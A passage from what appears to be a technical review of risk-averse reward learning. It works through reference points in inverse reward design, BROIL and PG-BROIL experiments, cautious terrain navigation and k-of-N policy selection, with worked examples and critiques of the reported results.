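Savage's regret rule satisfies the axiom. It measures how far each action falls short of the best entry in each column, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the original table, action 1 has shortfalls of 0 and 1, action 2 has shortfalls of 3 and 0, and the rule picks action 1. Adding a third action that scores −1 under A and 7 under B changes the largest shortfalls to 5, 4 and 5, so the rule switches to action 2. This breaks another axiom, that adding an option should not change the choice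 unless the new option is chosen.

Comparing every option with one fixed alternative avoids both faults. A bonus added to every option in a column cancels out, and a new option doesn't affect the scores of the old ones. But somebody has to choose the alternative, and the planner will favour it whenever the samples disagree.

### Three reference points in inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtracted a reference value cᵢ from each sample's score, so a path ξ scores wᵢᵀφ(ξ) − cᵢ. They tried three kinds of reference value.

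The first reference point is the initial state. The planner shifts the features so that the robot's starting square is worth zero under every sampled reward function. Staying there then carries no risk, and the robot moves only if it finds something better under every sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this desirable when the posterior gives little information about what to do. But it depends on the robot starting somewhere harmless. If the robot starts on terrain the designer never considered, staying there becomes the safe default and leaving looks risky.

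The second is the training feature counts φ̃. A path with the same counts scores zero under every sample, so an uncertain robot tries to collect the features it would have collected in training.

The third is the log normaliser:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢᵀφ(ξ)) dξ

The integral covers all the paths open to the robot. After the subtraction, a path's score is the logarithm of the probability that a noisy planner with weights wᵢ would take it. A path does well if it compares reasonably well with the alternatives under every sample. When one path is much better than the rest, cᵢ is close to that path's return, so the rule behaves much like Savage's. Both rules also depend on which other options exist.

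The three references can lead to three different choices. In the example below, the robot has three options and the planner has two samples. The last three columns give each option's lowest score after subtracting the reference.

| Option | Sample A | Sample B | Reference: staying put | Reference: training counts | Reference: log normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −12.0 |
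| Route like those in training | 5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −7.0 |
| Shortcut over new ground | 12 | −6 | −6 | −5 | −6.3 |

With the initial state as the reference, the robot doesn't move, because even the familiar route might lose 1. With training counts, it takes the familiar route. With the log normaliser, it takes the shortcut, because missing a possible gain of 12 counts as a larger loss than the possible damage. Treating missed gains as losses can therefore lead a cautious planner to enter the terrain that caution was meant to make it avoid.

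The choice of reference made a substantial difference in the preliminary comparison of planners, and training feature counts performed best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. The test map contains a new kind of square, but the robot can usually still find a path like those available in training. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation and leave the question to future work.

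The explanation is plausible, since the test map differed from the training map only by a little lava. A path that matches the training counts contains no lava, so the default was already close to the behaviour that scored well in the experiment. On a map where every route crossed something new, the robot could not match the training counts, and this reference might lose its advantage. The result also suggests that the robots with the initial-state reference did not freeze, since a robot that never moved would have touched no lava.

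### The demonstrator as the reference

BROIL can apply its mixture of average and CVaR to either the policy's absolute return or its baseline regret, which is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same sampled reward. Higher baseline regret is better, despite the name. Brown and colleagues cite earlier findings in reinforcement learning that comparison with a baseline is more appropriate when a good baseline policy is available.

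The demonstrator's full policy is rarely available, so the planner averages the discounted feature counts of her demonstrations to get μ̂_E. Her estimated return under sample i is then wᵢᵀμ̂_E, which is a constant for each sample in BROIL's linear program. These constants do not affect which policy is best in the average term, so both measures lead to the same policy at λ = 1. However, they can change which samples fall in the tail through the CVaR constraints.

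For a linear reward, Javed and colleagues split baseline regret into one term per feature j:

baseline regret under sample i = Σⱼ wᵢ[j] ( μ_π[j] − μ̂_E[j] )

If the policy collects as much of a feature as the demonstrator did, the term in brackets is zero and uncertainty about the feature's weight adds no risk. The agent takes a risk by collecting more of a feature that may be bad, or less of one that may be good. Risk therefore comes from the product of how far the policy departs from the demonstrator on a feature and how much that feature's weight varies across the samples.

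The next table gives an example of both. In every sample, dirt is worth −1 per square and grass −3, but lava is worth −10, 0 or +10, depending on the sample. The last three columns give baseline regret.

| Route | Dirt | Grass | Lava | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 16 | 0 | 0 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Shortcut | 8 | 0 | 2 | −6 | +14 | +34 |

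The detour crosses different amounts of dirt and grass than the demonstrator's path, but each terrain's weight is the same in every sample, so the detour gains 6 without risk. The shortcut gains more on average but does badly in the worst samples. Javed and colleagues point out that an agent with this objective can still outperform the demonstrator. It imitates her where the weights are uncertain and improves on her where they are well known.

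The protection works only if she avoided the hazard herself. If she had crossed two squares of lava without knowing what it was, an agent that went around them would be departing from her path, and it would lose 20 under the sample that gives each lava square a reward of +10.

In the table's example, absolute return would lead to the same choice, because the demonstrator's return is −22 under every sample and subtracting a constant doesn't change how the plans rank. The two measures can lead to different choices only when the demonstrator's return varies across samples, which requires uncertainty about the rewards for features she visited.

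### The red-and-white grid

Brown and colleagues built a small grid where this happens. Its cells are red or white, with unknown costs, and the task ends at an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent moves deterministically in four directions, and the discount factor is 0.95. It sees one demonstration, which stays on white cells and ends at the exit. The demonstration shows some preference for white over red and a preference for finishing. It doesn't show how costly red is, and it doesn't cover the states in the top right, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells.

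They drew 2,000 reward functions by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with β = 10 and every weight vector scaled to length one, and planned with α = 0.95. They compared the resulting policies with those of Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), the worst-case method of Syed and colleagues, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is risk-neutral.

| Method | Behaviour |
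|---|---|
| BROIL, absolute return, λ = 0 | Takes a shortcut through the red cell at the far right |
| BROIL, baseline regret, λ = 0 | Avoids red completely |
| BROIL, either measure, λ = 1 | Takes a shortcut through red cells |
| LPAL | Avoids red, but moves very randomly and may take long to finish |
| Maximum entropy | Moves very randomly, sometimes through red and sometimes away from the exit |

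The first row is surprising because the agent still drives over the suspect cells at λ = 0, the most cautious setting. Brown and colleagues explain that white cells probably carry a penalty too, so a long detour over them also risks a very low return. A made-up case with two equally likely samples shows how the two measures differ. The shortcut crosses one red cell and two white ones, while the detour and the demonstrator's route each cross six white cells.

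| | White weight | Red weight | Shortcut | Detour | Shortcut minus demonstrator | Detour minus demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample P | −0.70 | −0.71 | −2.11 | −4.20 | +2.09 | 0 |
| Sample Q | −0.10 | −0.99 | −1.19 | −0.60 | −0.59 | 0 |
| Worst case | | | −2.11 | −4.20 | −0.59 | 0 |

In absolute terms, the worst case is sample P, where every cell carries a large penalty and the short route limits the loss. Relative to the demonstrator, the detour loses nothing under sample P, because she would have incurred the same penalty. The remaining risk is sample Q, where red is much worse than white. In this example, the agent that uses baseline regret switches to the shortcut once λ passes 0.44. Brown and colleagues saw the same switch in the grid.

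Scaling the weights to length one, as in Bayesian REX, can hide a catastrophe. Suppose a third sample's penalty for red is fifty times its penalty for white. After scaling, its weights are about −0.02 and −1.00, so the shortcut scores −1.04. That is still better than sample P's −2.11, so the worst cases in absolute terms don't change and the agent still takes the shortcut. Baseline regret gives the right answer here, but it corrects only for arbitrary offsets. Multiplying one sample's weights by ten would still give it ten times the influence on either measure.

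The absolute-return policy also differed from the demonstration in one state. With β = 10, the inference allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator, and with a larger β the policy matched all of her moves. Brown and colleagues give a general warning that their policies may not match a person's intuition about safe behaviour, and the red shortcut is a good example.

### How fair the comparison was

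The original LPAL requires the user to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. Brown and colleagues dropped that requirement and let the opponent choose any weights, positive or negative, whose absolute values add up to at most one. The opponent's best move is then to put all the weight on the feature where the agent and the demonstrator differ most, with whichever sign hurts. LPAL's score becomes

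−maxⱼ | μ_π[j] − μ̂_E[j] |

This can never exceed zero, so the agent can do no better than match the demonstrator's counts exactly. Crossing fewer penalized cells than she did counts against it as much as crossing more. An agent that starts closer to the exit than she did can match her white count only by taking unnecessary steps, which probably explains much of the random movement. The change was reasonable for a task without known signs, but it removed the original method's ability to improve on the expert.

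Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning also matches feature counts, while keeping its actions as random as the match allows. Its poor results therefore come from both ignoring risk and acting randomly. BROIL at λ = 1 is a cleaner risk-neutral comparison because it uses the same posterior as the risk-averse versions of BROIL.

Brown and colleagues scored each grid policy under all 2,000 sampled reward functions, rather than a single true reward, and sorted the results. Both forms of BROIL did significantly better than LPAL and maximum entropy. The absolute-return policy had the flattest distribution of returns, and the baseline-regret policy had the better tail relative to the demonstrator. On a plot of average baseline regret against its CVaR, BROIL's curve lay above both LPAL and maximum entropy.

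The last result was guaranteed because BROIL searches all policies for the best mixture of average and CVaR on those 2,000 samples. No other policy could have beaten its curve on the same samples. The plot usefully shows the size of the gap, but it doesn't show that BROIL would do better for a real demonstrator.

A wrong posterior would not have shown up in these scores. If the demonstrator had been much more careless than β = 10 implies, or had cared about something other than the colour of the cells, all the samples could be misleading, and the policy would still score just as well on them. A stronger test would be to choose a true reward, generate a demonstration from it with a different kind of error than the model assumes, and score the policies under the true reward. This would also show which reference point is safer when the demonstrator is a poor guide, which the grid could not show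 because its only demonstration already avoided red.

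## Policy gradients and simulated robot tasks

BROIL's linear program requires a list of every state and the probability of every transition, but neither is usually available for a robot arm. Javed and colleagues built PG-BROIL for such problems. It keeps BROIL's weighted sum of average return and CVaR but replaces the table of occupancies with a neural network that chooses actions.

PG-BROIL improves the network with a policy gradient. It runs the current policy many times, then changes the network's parameters to make actions that turned out well more probable. It doesn't need the transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of the world's responses to the robot's actions. The probability of a run is the product of the action probabilities and the transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the network. PG-BROIL can therefore leave out the transition probabilities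 when it calculates how a small change in the parameters would affect the probability of a run.

### The training loop

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the runs.
2. Score every run under every sampled reward function. The average score under reward function i is vᵢ, an estimate of the policy's return if that reward function is true.
3. Find σ, the threshold in the CVaR formula, by trying each vᵢ in turn and keeping the best.
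4. Give every recorded action a weight, with extra emphasis on reward functions under which the policy does badly.
5. Adjust the network in proportion to those weights, and start again.

Scoring the runs under 20 reward functions instead of one takes more computation but no extra runs, and collecting runs is often the slowest part of this kind of training.

The weight on the action taken at step t of a run is

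wₜ = Σᵢ pᵢ Φₜ,ᵢ ( λ + (1 − λ) 1[vᵢ ≤ σ] / (1 − α) )

Here pᵢ is the probability of reward function i. Φₜ,ᵢ is usually the advantage, which measures how much better the action is under reward function i than the policy's average action in that state. The term 1[vᵢ ≤ σ] is one if the policy's return under that reward function is in the tail, and zero otherwise. The program can treat σ as fixed during the update because σ is already at its best value, where small changes to it barely affect the objective.

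At λ = 1, the tail term disappears and the weight is the average advantage over all the reward functions, which gives ordinary policy-gradient training on the mean reward. At λ = 0, only the reward functions in the tail count, so the update makes actions more probable if they have a high advantage under the reward functions on which the current policy does worst. Dividing by 1 − α makes up for the tail's small probability.

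Suppose the current policy enters the uncertain patch from the earlier example, and α is 0.96, the value Javed and colleagues used for this task. The table shows how the emphasis shifts by giving the multiplier on each reward function's advantage.

| Return under this reward | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
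| λ = 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The multipliers in the last row should add up to 1, because the worst 4% of the distribution consists entirely of the −500 outcome. They add up to 1.25 because the indicator in the printed gradient formula cannot split an outcome at the tail's boundary, so it counts the full 5% probability of that outcome. The exact CVaR formula counts only the 4% inside the tail.

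The error is larger when there are few reward functions and would be negligible with thousands of samples. With seven equally likely reward functions and α = 0.95, the worst has a probability of 0.143 and the formula divides it by 0.05, so the tail term counts 2.86 times as much as it should. A robot trained with the formula as printed would be more cautious than its λ implies.

If the user chooses baseline regret instead of absolute return, the program subtracts the demonstrator's return from each vᵢ before finding σ, and the rest of the update stays the same.

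### Tasks with a given distribution over rewards

In three tasks, Javed and colleagues supplied the distribution over rewards themselves, so errors in reward inference could not affect the results.

CartPole is a standard problem in which a cart moves along a track and balances a pole. In the modified version, the reward at each step is the cart's position times an unknown number b, which takes one of seven values from −1 to 0.2. Positions left of the centre are negative, so a negative b makes the reward positive on the left. One unit to the left, the average reward is +0.4 per step and the worst is −0.2. At the centre, the reward is zero whatever b is.

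As λ fell, the learned policies had better CVaR and lower average return, as intended. The boundary error could change when moving left is worthwhile in this task. By calculation, λ must exceed 0.33 under the exact objective, but about 0.59 when the tail is counted 2.86 times.

In the point-mass task, a robot with drag and slightly random motion heads for a goal, with the patch of uncertain ground in its way. Each step costs the robot its squared distance from the goal, and being in the patch also adds one of the five amounts from the earlier example. (The printed formula subtracts those amounts, probably by mistake, which would make the worst case of entering only −50.)

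At high values of λ, the robot went straight through the patch. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the patch, and at low values it took a longer path that avoided the patch almost entirely.

In the Reacher task, a simulated arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target on a flat surface. Inside a red circle, the reward function adds 2 with probability 0.8, subtracts 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise adds nothing. The average is +1.4, so a risk-neutral arm should enter the circle. The arm entered it in fewer episodes as λ fell.

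These tasks show that the method can produce behaviour ranging from bold to cautious without a model of the environment. Like the machine-replacement study, they provide little evidence about unspecified hazards.

Javed and colleagues also report that λ had little or no effect unless α was above 0.8. This doesn't obviously follow from the exact objective. In the point-mass task, the CVaR of entering at α = 0.8 is −135, so at λ = 0 the robot should go round unless the detour scores below −135. They don't report the detour's score or say which tasks they varied α in, so the reason could be either a low-scoring detour or imperfect training.

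### Instability near λ = 0

In the point-mass task, the policy trained with λ = 0.2 had both a higher average return and a higher CVaR than the policy trained with λ = 0. At λ = 0 the objective is CVaR alone, so perfect training would have produced a policy with the highest possible CVaR. BROIL's linear program would have found the best policy, but policy-gradient training can stop at a worse one.

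Javed and colleagues suspect the indicator in the formula, because it makes a reward function's weight change abruptly when its return crosses σ. The formula does behave badly in one common situation, when the robot avoids the patch on every recorded run. All five reward functions then give exactly the same return, so all five satisfy vᵢ ≤ σ. At λ = 0 and α = 0.96, their multipliers add up to 25, compared with 1.25 when the robot enters the patch. Many training programs rescale the weights in each batch, which would cancel most of this jump.

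To test the explanation, they replaced CVaR with a smooth alternative, the entropic risk measure:

ERM = −(1/a) log E[ exp(−aX) ]

The parameter a controls caution. Near zero the measure approaches the mean, and for large a it approaches the worst case. Each reward function's weight in the gradient is proportional to pᵢ exp(−avᵢ), so weight shifts gradually towards the rewards under which the policy does badly. For a policy that enters the patch, the numbers are:

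| a | ERM | Share of the weight on the −500 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −3 | 8% |
| 0.01 | −210 | 91% |
| 0.1 | −470 | almost 100% |

The results were similar to those with CVaR, including the stability in CartPole. In the point-mass task, the robot crossed the edge of the patch at λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, whereas with CVaR it had stayed out at both values. The indicator is probably not the main cause, since removing it didn't help noticeably. The entropic measure also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as making a ten times larger, so the planner becomes more cautious. This is awkward for inferred rewards, whose scale is usually arbitrary. With CVaR, the planner makes the same choices in any units.

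A more likely cause is the size of the rare penalty. The few runs that touch the patch by accident score 500 lower under the worst reward function, which can obscure the much smaller differences in distance from which the robot learns to reach the goal. The entropic version has the same weakness. Putting some weight on the average adds a steadier signal, but at λ = 0.2 most of the weight is still on the tail, so this is not a complete explanation either.

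### Tails made of runs and tails made of rewards

Other researchers have found it hard to train policies with CVaR gradients when the tail consists of unlucky runs under a single known reward function. The standard method records a batch of runs, keeps the worst few per cent, and discards the rest. If the runs it keeps all fail with the same score, the gradient is zero. The method also tends to discard successful runs, so the agent learns little from them.

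Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, showed how serious this can be. In one of their mazes, the agent loses 1 per step and gains 16 at the goal. The short route passes a guard, who is present 20% of the time and then imposes a cost that averages 32. The long route avoids the guard and has the best CVaR over the worst 5% of runs. They trained each method six times:

| Method | Took the safe route | Took the guarded route | Never reached the goal |
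|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR gradient with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Javed and colleagues used it for every PG-BROIL task except CartPole. Return capping keeps every run but treats any return above a cap as equal to the cap. Mead and colleagues proved that this gives the same best policy as CVaR if the cap equals the best policy's VaR. The program has to estimate that VaR during training, and in the mazes the results were very sensitive to the minimum cap they set.

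Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, added a term based on VaR that can use every run. With batches of 20 runs and a 10% tail, the plain CVaR gradient used only two runs per batch and failed to learn a reasonable policy in their maze. Return capping earned high returns there but did not always find the safe route, while their method found it quickly. They have not proved that the new term converges from an arbitrary starting point.

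PG-BROIL's tail consists of reward functions rather than runs, so every run, successful or not, contributes to the estimated return and gradient under each reward function. The remedies for wasted runs therefore don't carry over directly. For example, capping a policy's average return under each reward function would remove the gradient from any reward function above the cap, as PG-BROIL already does at λ = 0.

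The shortage of tail samples also affects planning over inferred reward functions. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a CVaR estimate from N samples with a tail share of ε has an effective sample size of only εN. For the tasks with inferred rewards, Javed and colleagues ran 20,000 steps of MCMC and kept just 20 reward functions. At α = 0.95, the tail is then a single reward function, so CVaR equals the worst case in the sample. BROIL used CVaR to avoid depending on one extreme sample, but 20 reward functions are too few to provide that advantage at this α.

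Using more posterior samples should make the gradient estimate more accurate. Wang and colleagues, who apply a policy gradient to CVaR over uncertain dynamics, prove that the expected squared error of their estimate is at most a constant divided by the number of samples. Going from 20 samples to 2,000 would reduce that bound by a factor of 100 and, with linear rewards, would add little computation. It would not fix the instability in the point-mass task, however, because that task's five reward functions are the entire distribution.

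### TrashBot

In the remaining tasks, the robot inferred the reward from ranked demonstrations using Bayesian REX. TrashBot moves around a white area with a gray border, and should pick up trash and stay out of the gray. Each time it collects a piece, a new one appears somewhere in the white area. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to make three pairs of demonstrations. The pairs show that picking up trash is good, that entering the gray is bad, and that a run with more trash and less time in the gray is better. The reward has three features: being in the gray, being in the white, and picking up trash.

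Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. GAIL and its risk-averse version, RAIL, also imitate the demonstrations, and all three received only the better demonstration from each pair. Preference-based reinforcement learning trains on the single most likely reward function, and Bayesian REX trains on the mean of the posterior. The figures are per 100-step episode, averaged over ten training runs with 100 test episodes each.

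| Method | Trash collected | Steps in the gray |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |
| Preference-based learning | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

The inferred weights may explain why the others did badly. The most likely reward function put a large weight on trash and a small positive weight on white, and the robot trained on it collected reward mostly by staying in the white. The mean reward gave white and trash roughly equal weights, but an episode has up to 100 steps in the white and only a few pieces of trash, so almost all the available reward came from staying in the white. In PG-BROIL's posterior, many reward functions gave white a negative weight. A robot that stays in the white does badly under those,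 so the tail term pushed it to collect trash. Weights on white and trash were also negatively correlated (−0.46 in one set of 20 samples), so reward functions that penalised white tended to give trash a larger weight.

PG-BROIL's robot improves on the Bayesian REX robot, but caution may not be the reason. Trash always appears in the white area, so a robot can collect it without giving up the reward for staying there. If every position is either white or gray, PG-BROIL's robot spent 99.9 steps in the white and collected 8.4 pieces of trash, while the Bayesian REX robot spent 98.8 steps in the white and collected 1.6. The Bayesian REX robot was trained to maximise the mean reward, which puts equal positive weights on white and trash and penalises gray. PG-BROIL's robot scores higher on that reward, so the Bayesian REX training failed to find a good policy for it. Javed and colleagues similarly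 think that preference-based learning got stuck at a local maximum.

PG-BROIL at λ = 1 has the same objective as Bayesian REX, so the change in behaviour is striking. With 20 samples and α = 0.95, lowering λ to 0.8 raises the weight on the worst reward function from 5% to 24%, provided σ equals the lowest return. This apparently made trash worth chasing early in training. A robot trained on the mean reward with more exploration, or from several starting points, might have closed much of the gap.

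In an additional TrashBot comparison in the paper's appendix, PG-BROIL still collected more trash than GAIL but no longer avoided the gray area almost entirely. It collected 9.2 pieces and spent 2.04 steps in the gray, about twenty times as many as in the main table. GAIL, after 82 times as much training, collected 3.3 pieces and spent 0.35 steps in the gray.

### Reacher with shifted goals

The second Reacher experiment is closer to Lavaland, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about the hazard. The reward has one feature for being at the target and one for being in an uncertain region. Javed and colleagues trained an agent, saved its policy at different stages, and ranked six of the resulting demonstrations by true reward. In these demonstrations, the uncertain region was never near the target, and the arm never entered it. The researchers then moved the target so that the region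 sometimes lay between it and the arm.

The results are averages per 200-step episode, over three training runs with 100 test episodes each. PG-BROIL used α = 0.9 and λ = 0.15.

| Method | Steps in the uncertain region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Preference-based learning | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
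| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

Every sampled reward function gave the target a strongly positive weight. The weight on the uncertain region ranged from −1 to +1, as we would expect for a feature whose weight still follows its prior. This weight happened to be positive both on average and in the most likely reward function, so robots trained on either the mean reward or the most likely one were rewarded for entering the region.

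Those signs were positive by luck, since the average of 20 samples from a prior symmetric around zero is as likely to be negative as positive. If the average had been negative, the mean reward would have penalised the region and Bayesian REX might have avoided it too. PG-BROIL would avoid the region either way, as long as a few of the sampled weights were strongly negative. The experiment therefore supports the case for caution better than TrashBot does, but the size of the gap between 13.5 and 1.7 depends partly on chance.

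The number of steps spent at the target measures progress on the task, and Lavaland had no such measure. PG-BROIL did the task while avoiding the uncertain region. GAIL and RAIL entered that region about as rarely but hardly ever stayed at the target.

The spreads are wide, and with only three training runs per method, it is hard to know how often a new run would repeat the pattern. Bayesian REX's standard deviation of 35.0 is more than twice its mean of 13.5, which suggests that a minority of episodes account for most of the steps in the region. The difference between 102.0 and 94.5 steps at the target is too small to mean much.

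### Atari Boxing

In Atari Boxing, the score is hits landed minus hits received. Javed and colleagues took four games from a barely trained agent and ranked them by score, which gave three preferences. The reward has features for hitting the opponent, getting hit and staying away.

PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 ± 13.5 over three training runs, with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.3. The other five methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. The mean reward and the most likely reward both put a high weight on landing hits, so agents trained on them stayed close to the opponent and ignored the risk of being hit. Some sampled reward functions gave more weight to defence, so PG-BROIL learned to avoid punches as well as throw them.

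The gap is large even compared with the spread. As in TrashBot, though, the danger was familiar, because boxers get hit in ordinary play. Three preferences were too few to establish how much getting hit matters. PG-BROIL handled sparse evidence about known features better, which is useful but not the same as avoiding a danger nobody foresaw.

### What the simulations leave untested

All of these tasks are simulations with small, hand-built sets of features, and each hazard has its own feature. In Reacher, the robot needed a hand-built detector for the uncertain region before it could be cautious about it. The earlier Lavaland experiments included a raw-observation condition without such features, but Javed and colleagues leave learning from raw images to future work.

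For both TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the λ that gave the best results. They could find it because they knew the real goal and could count trash or punches, but a user who knew the goal that precisely would have less need to infer it. The values in the three learning tasks were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.3, so there is no obvious default. In TrashBot, one of the failures they illustrate comes from λ = 0.7, close to the best value. Picking the best of several settings also makes the reported results somewhat optimistic, though this selection alone is unlikely to explain the large leads.

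Javed and colleagues report no comparison with BROIL's linear program. On a grid small enough for both methods, the linear program gives the exact optimum, so the difference would have shown how much return and CVaR the gradient method loses through imperfect training. The comparison would also have helped to explain the failure at λ = 0.

Learning by trial and error is a further problem for physical robots. BROIL can reject a route by calculation, but PG-BROIL usually learns to avoid a region by entering it during training and scoring the visit under the sampled rewards. At the listed settings, TrashBot trained for 200,000 steps and Reacher for 3.2 million. Mistakes in a simulator do no damage, but a real robot could destroy itself or something else long before it learned to avoid a hazard. Training in simulation first prevents this only if the simulator contains the hazard, and the designers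 may have had no reason to include one that nobody specified.

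## Unfamiliar terrain and unfamiliar inputs

Javed and colleagues' Reacher arm relied on a hand-built detector for the uncertain region and on reward functions sampled by MCMC. Other researchers have tried to reduce these requirements. One navigation method replaces the sampling with a list of 64 weight vectors, another learns its reward functions from images without terrain labels, and a third replaces the posterior with a range of plausible probabilities.

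### Mud that no demonstration contained

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), Ellis, Wigness and colleagues wanted a ground robot to learn from a few demonstrations which terrain to drive on, and to avoid terrain that the demonstrations never covered. They illustrate the problem with a robot that has never encountered water, and in their experiments the terrain missing from the demonstrations was mud.

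All the experiments used a simulated wheeled robot in a simulated village. A person steered the robot through a part of the village without mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt and off the grass. The reward is linear, with one weight each for grass, mud and asphalt, and each weight can be −2, −1, 0 or +1. That makes 4³ = 64 possible weight vectors, few enough to compute the posterior probability of each one using the maximum-entropy likelihood. The probability that a terrain has a particular weight is the sum of the probabilities of all the vectors that give it that weight.

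The program then turns these probabilities into a single weight per terrain. It measures how evenly they are spread using the normalised entropy, which is 0 if one weight is certain and 1 if all four are equally probable. If the entropy is at least 1 − ε, the robot uses the lowest weight, −2; otherwise it uses the average. Where each square has one terrain type, using the lowest weight is the same as Lavaland's per-step minimum, applied only to terrains whose weights are almost completely uncertain. The weights stay fixed after training, so the robot plans with an ordinary cost map.

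Ellis and colleagues tried a nearly uniform prior and an informed one that encoded preferences between terrains. They compared both with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

| | Grass | Mud | Asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, uniform prior | 0.974 | 0.981 | almost 0 |
| Weight, uniform prior | −0.258 | −0.687 | 1.000 |
| Entropy, informed prior | 0.759 | 0.797 | almost 0 |
| Weight, informed prior | −0.687 | −1.253 | 1.000 |
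| Weight, maximum entropy | −0.304 | 0.000 | 0.567 |

With ε set to 0.01, the threshold was 0.99. Mud fell just below it under the uniform prior and well below it under the informed one. The cautious rule therefore never took effect, and every Bayesian weight in the table is a posterior average. Planning with average weights ignores the uncertainty, so the robots were risk-neutral even though this was a test of risk-averse learning.

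They still treated mud as worse than grass because of the prior. The figures for mud under the uniform prior match probabilities of 28% for each of −2, −1 and 0, and 16% for +1. This is almost the same as the prior, whose average is negative. The prior excludes vectors that give all three terrains the same weight, which makes +1 less likely for mud once asphalt is known to be +1. No demonstration contains mud, so the maximum-entropy method leaves mud's weight at its starting value of zero, and its robot preferred mud to grass. Ellis and colleagues accept that different starting weights might have kept such a robot out of the hazard, but point out that this would not solve the general problem.

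The robots drove three test routes, five times each. The table gives the share of time in the mud, with the average path length in brackets.

| Method | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 20.9% (336) | 0% (436) | 0% (455) |
| Informed prior | 6.2% (343) | 0% (431) | 0% (493) |
| Maximum entropy | 31.2% (327) | 17.2% (267) | 89.9% (465) |

With the uniform prior, avoiding the mud made the second route 63% longer, but the third route was slightly shorter. The differences in exposure to mud are large, and Ellis and colleagues report very small p-values for the informed prior against maximum entropy. But the five runs on each route had the same start and goal and differed only through mapping errors, so the p-values don't show how the method would do in another village. The informed prior's advantage on the first route is also weak evidence about unspecified hazards,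 because the demonstrations gave no information about mud and mud's lower weight must have come from what the researchers put into the prior.

The threshold would have been hard to set well because entropy barely distinguishes a terrain the demonstrator never saw from one she saw and avoided. With the uniform prior, only values of ε between about 0.019 and 0.026 would have given mud, but not grass, the lowest weight. Ellis and colleagues report that both terrains receive −2 at ε = 0.05, which leaves the robot no reason to prefer grass.

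The simulation also made the robot's task easier by supplying perfect terrain labels, including one for mud, and letting the robot map the area before planning. Ellis and colleagues list the need for a terrain indicator as a limitation and suggest learning features from raw sensor data instead.

### Drawing N reward functions and using the k worst

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) removed the terrain labels. Their agent learns from examples of images, actions and the rewards that followed, so it needs plenty of reward data from familiar situations. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward, each with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order. The networks' predictions are mostly similar for familiar images but can differ for new ones. The ensemble replaces a posterior over rewards, and its prior is implicit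 in how the networks are built and trained.

The agent then finds a policy with the k-of-N rule, which comes from earlier work by Chen and Bowling. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the ensemble.
2. Calculate the current policy's return under each one.
3. Average the k reward functions with the lowest returns.
4. Shift the policy towards actions that do well under that average.

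The ratio k/N corresponds to CVaR's tail share, 1 − α. If k equals N, the agent maximises average return. If k is 1 and N is large, it plans for something close to the worst case. As N grows with k/N held fixed, the k-of-N score approaches CVaR.

At small N the rule can be much milder than CVaR. The 1-of-20 rule scores a policy by its expected lowest return in twenty draws. In the earlier example of the uncertain patch, twenty draws include the −500 candidate 64% of the time, and the expected lowest return is about −330, compared with −500 for CVaR at α = 0.95.

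The policy update uses counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from game playing that improves the choice in each state separately. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the policies approach the best k-of-N score as the number of rounds grows. They ran 100 rounds, after which the proven limit on the error for their driving task is still more than 44 times the largest possible reward, too loose to guarantee anything. Returns levelled off quickly in practice, which is better evidence of convergence.

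### Cautious actions that become harder to find

In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten actions each name a digit, earning +1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, which the researchers call asking for help, always earns +0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent receives pictures of clothing or letters, for which no digit is correct.

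Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested each agent both by having it plan for a whole collection of new images at once and by having it plan for each image separately. The table shows how often each agent asked for help.

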